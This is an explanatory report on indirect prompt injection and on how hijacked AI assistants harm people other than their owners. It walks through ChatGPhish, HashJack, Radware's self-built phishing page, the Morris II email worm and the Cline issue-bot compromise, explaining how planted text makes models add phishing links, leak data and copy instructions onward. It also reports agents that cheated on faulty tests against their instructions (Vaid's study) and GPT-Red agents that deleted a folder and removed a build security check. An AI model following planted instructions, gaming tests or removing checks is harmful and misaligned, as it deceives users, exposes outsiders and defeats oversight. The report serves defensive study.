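# Hijacked AI assistants and the people who trust their output

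## How a hijacked assistant comes to harm people other than its owner

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for someone. Many assistants now read material that neither their makers nor their users wrote, such as web pages, incoming email, shared documents and the comments in a software project. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an assistant is likely to read, and the assistant follows them even though the attacker has no authority to direct it. An assistant is hijacked when it carries out an attacker's instructions while appearing to work normally.

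The person or organisation that runs a hijacked assistant can lose files, passwords or money. The assistant's summaries, links, code, advice and messages also reach customers, colleagues, patients and other programs. These recipients can be harmed even if they have never used the assistant, and they seldom know what it read before writing to them.

### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the person's request and the text of the page, and sends them to the model together. Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026) that the model receives a single sequence, in which nothing marks one part as instructions and another as text to work on.

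In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an older weakness of websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the system follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as data.

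Developers try to restore the division between instructions and data. They train models to rank real instructions above anything in the data that looks like one, and they label outside content as such, which Microsoft found makes injection harder. According to David C, these measures make injection less likely but don't guarantee against it. An owner may reasonably accept the remaining risk in return for a useful tool, but a person who receives a forwarded summary has not agreed to that risk.

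*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test, from late 2026, of how far the page a person sees can differ from the text a model reads. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six hidden instructions for AI assistants. Two never reached a model, but the other four arrived as ordinary page text, just as the collection days did. A person looking at the page saw an annual charge of £52, while the model received the same charge and, further down, a request to say that the service was free.

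In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The algebra was right and nobody was harmed, but text the reader could not see had changed what the assistants took their task to be.

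### The first full statement

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed the attacker was the person typing, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, which named indirect prompt injection and gave the first full account of it. They argued that once an application fetches outside text for a model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing an untrusted page becomes similar to running a stranger's program. The attacker only needs a place to leave text that the model will fetch, and doesn't need access to the victim's account or machine.

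The researchers tested the idea on several systems, including an application they built themselves and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Their application could search, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, but all its content was prepared and it had no connection to real systems. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 at the time and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. The researchers altered pages only on their own machine, so no member of the public encountered the planted text.

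Bing Chat followed instructions planted in a web page. It urged its user to claim a gift card that did not exist, offered disguised links and gave false summaries of search results. The chat window blocked some requests when a user typed them, but the same requests went through when they came from a page. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. In the mock email application, the hijacked model sent the planted instructions to people in the address book, whose own assistants might then read them.

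Greshake and colleagues meant these demonstrations to show that such attacks were possible, and they reported worked examples rather than success rates. An attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers also acted as Bing Chat's user themselves, so they showed what a hijacked model would write but not how many people would believe it. Besides the user, the paper named email recipients and automated systems with little oversight as possible targets.

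### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a related problem in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on the compiler's use, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its own home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

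The code had been correct when its author wrote it, and nobody had broken in. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. If customers had been required to supply a capability instead of a file name, a customer with no right to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

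The comparison holds in its main point. An assistant can use its owner's mailbox, files, tools and reputation, and an attacker who has none of these can use them by supplying the assistant with text.

The comparison with Tymshare's compiler is weaker when it comes to who gave the orders. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and to name an output file, and the only error was over whose permission covered writing to that file. Someone who plants text in a web page has no right to give the assistant instructions. The mistake therefore comes earlier, when the model treats text it reads as a request.

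The remedy also carries over only in part. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to use conventional software to limit what a confused one can do. The post recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. This protects files and bank accounts but does much less to protect a summary, because an assistant needs no special privilege to write a false sentence, and a permission check cannot distinguish a false sentence from a true one. Hardy's billing file belonged to the company that ran the compiler, but when an attacker abuses a reader's trust instead of a file permission, the loss can fall on someone with no connection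 to the machine.

### Owners, users and outsiders

The attacker plants the instructions, and the developer trains the model. The owner is the person or organisation that deploys the assistant, which acts on their behalf. An owner could be a shop, a hospital, or an individual with an email assistant. A user makes requests of the assistant, and may be the owner, one of the owner's staff, or a customer.

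An outsider is someone who did not choose the assistant, does not give it instructions and may not know that it exists, such as the recipient of an email the assistant writes. (In their rules for models, developers similarly distinguish "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from everyone else.) Other software can also receive the assistant's output, for instance a second company's assistant or a program that installs whatever code it receives. A "downstream party" is any person or system other than the owner that receives the assistant's output and relies on it. The term covers outsiders, other software and the user of someone else's assistant.

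One person or company can hold several of these roles. A woman who asks a public chatbot to summarise a web page is its user and, if the summary contains a fraudulent link, also the person deceived. The company behind the chatbot is often both its developer and its owner, though "owner" is a slightly awkward fit because the company deploys the chatbot but the chatbot is doing a task for her. Suppose she then asks it to draft an email to her brother about the same page, and the email includes the link. Her brother is an outsider who did not choose the chatbot and cannot see what it read, and the message comes from his sister.

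An attacker may also be a supplier, job applicant or seller who has every right to publish the page in question, but that does not entitle them to direct somebody else's assistant.

### Passing on and acting

A hijacked assistant can pass on bad content, such as false advice, a link to a fraudulent page or unsafe code. This content does harm only if someone trusts it. The assistant can also act directly on another system by making a payment, changing a record or deleting a file, and that damage may be done before anyone reads its output.

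Attackers have tried both to make assistants take harmful actions directly and to mislead people through the assistants' output. The security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). Another security firm, Barracuda, found phishing emails (messages that pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or money) written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Someone who would distrust the email might still believe an assistant's summary of it because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept the output of automated systems.

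The effect of passed-on advice depends on who receives it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a case in which the attacker is a seller who controls only the content about its own product. The seller could not see the user's data, alter the listed facts or give the assistant new permissions. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models each played the user, who made the final choice. In all 18 combinations of setting and user model, the simulated users chose the seller's product more often when its content included instructions for the assistant than when the content was neutral. The average increases in the three settings were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points.

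Those are large effects for an attacker with so little access. But the product always met the user's core requirements, so choosing it was never absurd. No humans took part, so the figures show only how language models respond to an assistant's advice. People may be harder or easier to sway.

Some cases fall between passing on information and acting. Sending an email is an action on the owner's account, but a human recipient still has to believe the message before it hurts anyone. If the recipient is a program, its configuration determines what it trusts. A build system that runs every piece of code it receives in effect trusts the sender in advance, and no person decides whether to run the code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same weakness among cooperating agents, where one compromised agent can spread an attacker's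 aims because its peers trust it.

Harm to the owner is a separate matter. In the October 2026 theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attacker used an engineer's compromised computer together with an AI tool belonging to Binance, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The article doesn't mention injected instructions, and it says that Binance is repaying its customers.

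### An invented example: the supplier's document

A kitchen retailer uses an assistant to summarise documents from its suppliers. One supplier sends an installation sheet for a new oven, in which somebody has planted instructions for the assistant. The summary is accurate about dimensions and wiring, but the planted instructions cause the assistant to add a web address where buyers can supposedly register the guarantee. A sales clerk forwards the summary to a customer who had asked about the wiring, and the customer tries to register at that address, on a page that collects their card details.

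The retailer owns the assistant. The clerk, who works for the retailer, is the user, and the customer is an outsider. The developer is the company that trained the model. The supplier is the attacker if it planted the text. If someone else tampered with the file, the supplier only passed it on and may never hear of the tampering.

The clerk could open the original sheet, although the planted text might not be visible on the page. The customer has only the email and very little to check it against, but has good reason to trust it because the shop has already delivered an oven.

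Small changes to the story alter who is exposed. If the customer had asked a chatbot on the retailer's website, the customer would have been both a user of the retailer's assistant and the person deceived. If the assistant had sent the email itself, no clerk would have had the chance to notice an odd address, but the harm would still have depended on the customer believing the email. If the assistant could book deliveries and the planted text led it to cancel one in a courier firm's system, the harm would come from direct action and would not depend on anyone's belief.

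The summary might also go into a product database from which a price-comparison site automatically copies guarantee links. The site's software is then the downstream party, and it shows the link to people who have never heard of the retailer. By contrast, if planted text made the assistant send the retailer's cost prices to a rival, it would harm only the retailer, who owns the assistant.

Once someone spots the problem, the retailer can delete the sheet and correct the summary in an afternoon. But the forwarded email and its link stay in the customer's inbox until someone at the shop works out who received the email and writes to them again.

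## Phishing links in ChatGPT's page summaries, 2026

In the oven example, a clerk forwarded the bad link to the customer, but a chatbot can also show such a link directly to its user. On 29 May 2026 the security firm Permiso described a way to do this in OpenAI's ChatGPT and called it ChatGPhish. Text on a web page could make ChatGPT's summary of that page include links, warnings and images chosen by an attacker. Here OpenAI is the owner, and the user who reads the summary is the downstream party.

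### What Permiso demonstrated

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes tests in the Firefox browser, where a menu option sends the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. The researchers took the introductory page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and added instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then immediately added a fake security notice about the user's account, with a link to an address the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page.

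In another version, the answer contained a QR code. Scanning it makes the reader's phone open an address the reader has never seen written out. The browser's blocklist and the password manager on the computer can't check that address.

A third version needed no click or scan. ChatGPT's website automatically loaded the images in an answer when it appeared. If an image was on an attacker's server, the server recorded the reader's IP address (which identifies an internet connection), browser type and the time. According to Permiso, this is enough to confirm that a particular person has read a particular page through ChatGPT, which could help someone prepare a later attack.

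The researchers repeated the test on their own page about Kosovo, in case GitHub was responsible, and got the same result. They don't blame Firefox either, since the browser only passed the page's text along. Two months earlier, Permiso had reported a similar problem with Microsoft Copilot's email summaries.

The researchers controlled all the pages and servers involved. The Hacker News (2026) presented the attack as hypothetical, and Permiso gave worked examples but no success rate.

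### OpenAI's response

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for software makers. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the behaviour from the details supplied. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. It was marked "not applicable", and later a duplicate of an earlier report, so OpenAI apparently already knew of this problem or a similar one. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published three weeks later.

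Permiso's timeline lists no fix. On 31 May, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded that OpenAI did not seem to have made one. A day later, Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) reported that the outlet had asked OpenAI for comment, but included no reply. OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since, but there is no public date for a fix.

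### The model and the display software

Both the model and the software that displays its output failed here. The model followed the planted text, as in any indirect prompt injection. It writes links and images as text in Markdown, a simple notation that the display software turns into clickable links and visible pictures. That software made a link from a stranger's page look the same as one ChatGPT had supplied itself.

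Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the work, argues in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the display software can enforce security more reliably than the model, because attackers need only one route past a model's safeguards. Ahmeti says the software should track where content came from. Links taken from a summarised page would then look different from the assistant's own, outside images would not load automatically, and the software would treat a QR code as the web address it contains.

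This is a good argument for links and images, because display software can apply the same rule every time, while a model resists planted text only some of the time. Ahmeti's remark that the issue was "not fundamentally a model problem" is harder to accept, because the display software would have had no fake notice to show if the model had ignored the planted text. An earlier disclosure had also shown that some harmful answers contain nothing a display rule could catch.

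### HashJack

In November 2025 the network security company Cato Networks published a technique for hiding instructions to AI assistants in a web address instead of on the page. A web address can end in a # sign followed by text called a fragment, which normally sets where on the page the browser goes. The browser never sends the fragment to the website, but some browser assistants received the whole address and followed instructions in the fragment. The website's owner would find nothing unusual in the page or the server's records.

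In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) tested five browser assistants on demonstration sites. Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas did not follow the instructions, but Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome did. These three added fake support contacts and login links to their answers, invented market news, gave unsafe technical instructions and presented a false medicine dose as an update. Comet, which can act on the web for its user, also sent account details to an outside address in the background.

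The three vendors handled the reports quite differently:

| Assistant | What happened to the planted links | Vendor's reply | State on 25 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Appeared as working links | Bugcrowd closed the July report as not applicable; in October Perplexity admitted mishandling it, and the case received a critical rating | Fixed on 18 November |
| Copilot for Edge | Appeared, but a click opened a confirmation box | Microsoft confirmed the August report in September | Fixed on 27 October |
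| Gemini for Chrome | Often turned into Google searches | Google rated the August report low severity and called the behaviour intended | Not fixed |

Comet can send data out by itself, which may explain part of the gap between "critical" and "low". It doesn't explain why Microsoft treated the problem as a fault to repair and Google did not, since their assistants misled the user in much the same ways.

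The false medicine dose is the example that Ahmeti's display rules would miss, because it was a plain sentence in the assistant's answer, with no link to label or image to block.

### Radware's demonstration

In early 2026, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack in which the assistant made the fraudulent page itself. According to Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, the instructions were planted in a shared document or an email that Copilot or ChatGPT read during an ordinary task. In one test, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied with a link to a file it had just written, which looked like an Amazon checkout and had fields for a password, an address and card details. Anything the user typed there went to the researchers' server.

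ChatGPhish showed every reader the same notice, while this page matched what the user had just asked for. The page could also collect information that the assistant had never had. In a second version, the file contained personal details the assistant could already access, such as a home address and daily routine, and sent them out as soon as the user opened it.

Radware reported its findings to Microsoft on 16 January, and Microsoft passed them to its product team. OpenAI received a report on 31 January. Four days later, Bugcrowd classed it as not applicable and relayed OpenAI's view that Radware had not shown how the attack differed from others that rely on persuading a victim to process or open a malicious file. When Radware tried again, the attack no longer worked on either product. Radware takes this as a sign that the specific routes it had used were closed, but cites no announcement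 from either company.

### Why the same link is more dangerous in an assistant's answer

OpenAI's objection has some merit. Radware's victim still had to click a link, open a downloaded file and enter card details, and people have fallen for that sequence for decades without a chatbot being involved. Radware replied that the victim starts the conversation and is waiting for the answer. A phishing email arrives unasked, often at a bad moment, and the recipient first has to decide to read it.

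A page summary also has no sender for the reader to check. An email shows its sender's address and has usually passed through a spam filter, and companies train their staff to look for unknown senders and misspelt domains. A summary mixes the page author's words with the assistant's in the same typeface.

A warning about someone's ChatGPT account would look absurd in a stranger's notes on a software project, but inside ChatGPT it appears roughly where a user might expect a real one from OpenAI. If the user forwards the summary to a colleague, the link is one step further from its origin, although none of the three firms tested that.

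Some of the usual protections still work. Permiso acknowledges that a user can hover over a link in ChatGPT to see where it leads, and that a password manager may flag an unfamiliar login page. These protections help much less against QR codes.

Nobody knows how much more often people would fall for such a link than for traditional phishing. Simonovich writes that success is far more likely, but none of the three reports gives a click rate or describes a trial with members of the public. All three firms sell security products, and Cato's report recommends its own. Their reasoning is plausible, but experiments on whether users notice a hijacked assistant, covered in a later section, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

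### Demonstrations and real abuse

ChatGPhish, HashJack and Radware's attack are demonstrations by researchers, and none of the three reports names a victim. eWeek wrote of a "campaign" by "threat actors", but Permiso had described a simulation. Barracuda did find phishing emails that attempted similar attacks outside the laboratory.

Criminals have also exploited people's trust in ChatGPT's website without hijacking an assistant. Palmer (2026) reported in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that in September 2026 the security firm Huntress found a campaign aimed at people searching for ChatGPT on Google. The attackers used a feature that lets anyone publish a customised version of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site, and named theirs "Plus 5.6" so that it would pass for an official model. Keverenge (2026) explains in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*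 that this version sent visitors to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a command on their computers. The command could install malware with access to files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone.

The attackers in that campaign built the chatbot themselves rather than using planted text to hijack an existing assistant. The campaign is still the best evidence that criminals see value in a link that appears on ChatGPT's own site.

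### The defences and what they cost

OpenAI's defences mostly address a different danger, the theft of the user's data. An attacker can try to make the assistant load a web address containing private information, then read that information in the server's records. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, noted that ChatGPT had begun to check whether an image was safe before displaying it. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that this check could be bypassed and that OpenAI had left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

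OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the later version of the safeguard. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains it, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI published this in January, but Permiso still saw outside images load automatically that spring.

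OpenAI says the check does not make a page trustworthy or stop a site from deceiving its visitors. It also argues for using warnings sparingly, because frequent false alarms teach people to click through without thinking. The confirmation box in Edge has the same drawback, and Chrome's practice of turning links into searches makes legitimate links less convenient too. Simonovich found that these two measures reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

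Lockdown Mode is a stricter, optional setting that limits ChatGPT's contact with the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, may not show images in ordinary answers, and cannot download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out long investigations and tasks by itself, stop working. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that this removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful, and OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

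A user who accepts those losses can still receive a false answer, because planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can affect what ChatGPT writes. Lockdown Mode would probably have blocked Permiso's QR code and tracking image, but the fake account notice could still have appeared as text.

Lockdown Mode's protection also depended on ChatGPT's display software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT's web page preview feature. A preview could open a window outside Lockdown Mode's restrictions, which an attacker could use to steal chats or show a fake ChatGPT update that led to malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

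eWeek advised readers to protect themselves by not asking ChatGPT to summarize web pages, or at least by keeping to websites they trust. Keeping to trusted sites helps less than it seems to, because Permiso's first test page was on GitHub, which programmers use every day, and HashJack worked without changing the trusted site.

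## An email assistant that passes hidden instructions to its owner's contacts

With ChatGPhish and HashJack, the person misled was using the assistant. An email assistant can also harm its owner's contacts by copying planted instructions into the messages it writes to them. Greshake and colleagues' mock email application sent out such copies in 2023. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) examined whether the copying could continue from one mailbox to another.

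The attack, Morris II, takes its name from the Morris worm of 1988, the first worm to spread across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris II was only text in an email, and the assistants did the copying.

### How the instructions travel

Many email assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software keeps the owner's mail in a searchable store. To draft a reply, it finds stored messages that resemble the task and gives them to the model as background.

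An attacker's email goes into the store with everything else. Later, the owner asks the assistant to draft a reply to someone else. The search happens to retrieve the attacker's email, and the model follows the instructions in it. The draft then contains a normal reply, a copy of the instructions and whatever else the attacker wanted added. Once the owner sends the reply, the recipient's assistant stores it too.

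The planted text changes an email's contents but not its recipients, so its copies reach the people the owner was already writing to. In the main test, the added content was private information from the owner's stored mail. None of it went back to the attacker, and Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as embarrassing people. But a mailbox also holds other people's details. One sample output included the name and phone number of a payroll contact, who had no way to keep them out of someone else's assistant.

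### What the researchers measured

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, tested text emails on Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0, and an image attachment on LLaVA, a model that reads pictures. In the image test, the email program forwarded the message based on the model's output, without waiting for the owner to ask for a draft. The researchers used their own emails and ran the victims' computers as virtual machines on their laptops.

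In a revised version from January 2025, Cohen and colleagues used emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose staff mail is public. They built mailboxes of 100 emails each for 20 employees, added the planted email to each mailbox, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 messages. When the model received 20 stored emails as background, about one in five replies contained both the copied instructions and some private information. The rate was similar when the model expanded a short draft, but lower when it wrote from a subject line alone, because the search found the planted email less often.

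A second test followed the instructions through 20 mailboxes in a row. More than 90% of attempts produced a full copy with private information up to the eleventh mailbox, and between 40% and 80% did so by the twentieth, depending on how much mail the model received. The rate also varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet staying near 100% throughout and Gemini 1.5 Pro falling to 64%.

In the chain test, the researchers gave the model the planted email at every step, so the results leave out the many times the search would not have found it. The one-in-five figure includes the search and is the better guide to how often a given email would pass the instructions on.

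The private information was also partly wrong. In a separate test that asked only for email addresses, the model invented about a quarter of the addresses it gave when it had ten emails to draw on, and more than a third when it had 100. A contact could receive false details about real people in an email that appears to come from a colleague.

### What the spread depended on

In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues renamed the attack RAGworm and reported that it spreads from each affected mailbox to 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how much email people send. At the earlier rate of one in five, reaching 20 new mailboxes would take about 100 emails written with the assistant, each to a different person whose assistant stores and reuses their mail.

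Suppose instead that only one recipient in ten has such an assistant. The same 100 emails would then affect two new mailboxes, and the spread would keep growing as long as that number stayed above one. If owners also read their drafts and stopped nine in ten of the bad ones, the number would drop to 0.2 and the spread would soon die out. These shares are invented, but they show how much the result depends on conditions outside the model. A recipient with no assistant can still receive the leaked details, but the copying ends there.

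Products already met the storage condition when the revised paper came out. Cohen and colleagues listed Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as at risk because both can draft messages from stored mail. They cited earlier research showing that Copilot indexes incoming messages. Their public code repository also includes a complete demonstration on Gemini for Google Workspace, so the attack worked on more than the researchers' own software.

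Automatic sending is a harder condition to meet. The tests treated every draft as a sent email, but the drafting features the paper describes in Copilot and Gemini leave the sending to the user. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the copied instructions and the list of private details were plainly visible in the draft. An owner who read it would probably delete them. That safeguard weakens as assistants do more by themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that can click and type in its user's browser just as the user would.

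The least certain condition is how many recipients have a suitable assistant. The security writer Daniel Miessler expects attackers to wait until most people have connected AI to their email and messages. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026, he writes that this could happen in late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast assumes that these assistants will follow planted text.

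### A detector that looks for copied text

Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. A self-copying instruction has to appear in both the email the model reads and the one it writes, so the detector measures how much of the new email's wording matches each stored message. If the overlap looks suspicious, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft. The detector needs no second AI model, so it runs quickly and uses little compute.

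The detector caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless emails when tested on Enron emails like those used to train it. The researchers then tried it on material it had not seen, including instructions with a different purpose, emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to drop its rules).

| Test material | Copies caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when set to catch every copy |
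|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, same instructions as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Instructions to write as a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Instructions to add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Instructions to advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The paper calls the detector robust to new kinds of attack. That is fair for the standard setting on Enron mail, but the detector could no longer catch every attack with few false alarms on the Clinton emails. A detector that flags four in five harmless emails is useless, and even the standard setting flagged about one in eight in that test.

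Missing a few copies matters more with a worm than with a single attack. If each infected mailbox would otherwise infect 20 others, a detector that misses 6.4% of copies still lets it infect about 1.3, which is enough for slow growth. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they presented it as a way to make attacks harder. DonkeyRail, the detector in the conference version, had a false alarm rate of 1.7% and added less than a twentieth of a second of delay.

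The paper also considers storing mail only from approved senders. This would keep out a stranger's first email, but not a copy sent by an approved colleague. Storing only sent mail and messages the owner has answered is stricter, but it leaves the assistant with less material to use when it writes.

### Later demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google, and later to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications. Two of them also worked on *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of hijacking Google's Gemini assistants. After the study, Google added protections that lowered the assessed risk. The study did not measure spread between mailboxes.

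In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that newer models could also copy planted instructions. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, had found the behaviour in June. One agent, answering an email, attached the entire original to its reply, including the planted instructions. Another deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and a third removed a security check from a software build script. If that happened in a real project, the people who later installed the software would be exposed without ever having dealt with the agent.

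The email and file cases used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a case in the workplace chat program Slack used GPT-5.5. All of them were simulated, and OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the instructions but not a second agent picking them up. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist this. The finding makes it hard to dismiss Morris II as a weakness of 2024's models. However, GPT-Red searches for attacks that work, so its successes don't show how often an ordinary planted email would succeed.

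As of early December 2026, no public report describes hidden instructions spreading from mailbox to mailbox outside a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review from August, concludes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible but was not itself seen on public email systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms spreading across several agent platforms, also in controlled research environments. Some headlines about "AI worms" refer to a different kind of attack. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, a language model breaks into computers on a closed test network without hijacking anyone's assistant.

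极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) retells a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another on a public wiki, including tips on cheating at their tasks. This is the closest real-world case to instructions spreading between hijacked assistants, though it did not involve hijacking.

### Assistants that rely on other assistants

An agent that relies on another agent's email, code or notes is a downstream party too. Developers' rules may tell it to treat such material as information, not commands, but it still has to decide what to believe and reuse. Researchers know little about how errors in those decisions build up over time. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers tested attacks that persist from one session to the next, as Morris II does in stored email.

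In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up teams of six coding agents and instructed one agent in each team to persuade the others of a belief. A message about AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Harmless causes such as protecting whales spread more easily. When the first agent could contact only one other, the idea seldom spread beyond that second agent. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited".

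In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation rather than hijacking, so there was no attacker or hidden instruction. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and they could report the fault instead. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

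Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly, since 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down nearly all of them.

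Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without any marks of acceptance. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Chance and earlier copying determined which agents had a cheating neighbour, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

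These figures cannot be used to estimate how often a hijacked assistant would take over others. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, which made a working cheat unusually tempting. Also, an agent that copies a teammate's trick is not obeying an outsider. The study does show that one agent's bad work can change what others do even if it contains no instructions. In the first experiment, the agents that cheated wrote their own code, so a detector that looks for copied text, like the Virtual Donkey, might find nothing.

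Cheating was also harder to correct once the system had approved it. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 82% still cheated if the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had left it unmarked. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

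## How a hijackable issue bot exposed Cline's users, February 2026

In February 2026, a weakness in an AI bot used by Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, seems to have put unwanted software on real people's computers, whereas Morris II had spread only in tests. Cline's maintainers used the bot to sort bug reports, and a stranger could use it to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Someone then published an unauthorised version, which developers downloaded about 4,000 times. These developers had chosen to use Cline, but they had given the bot no instructions, and most had probably never heard of the bot.

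### A bot that anyone could instruct

Software projects on GitHub use automated programs to test code, build releases and answer routine messages. Many of these programs now hand part of the work to a language model, which may sort bug reports, review proposed changes or help prepare a release. These tasks require the model to read text written by strangers.

Cline's maintainers added their issue bot on 21 December 2025. The bot was Anthropic's Claude, running through Anthropic's software for GitHub. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how the maintainers had set it up. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by filing an issue. The issue's title went straight into the bot's prompt, and the bot could run commands on the machine where it worked, so instructions planted in a title could make it run a stranger's program. Khan tried this on a copy of the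 project, and the bot complied every time.

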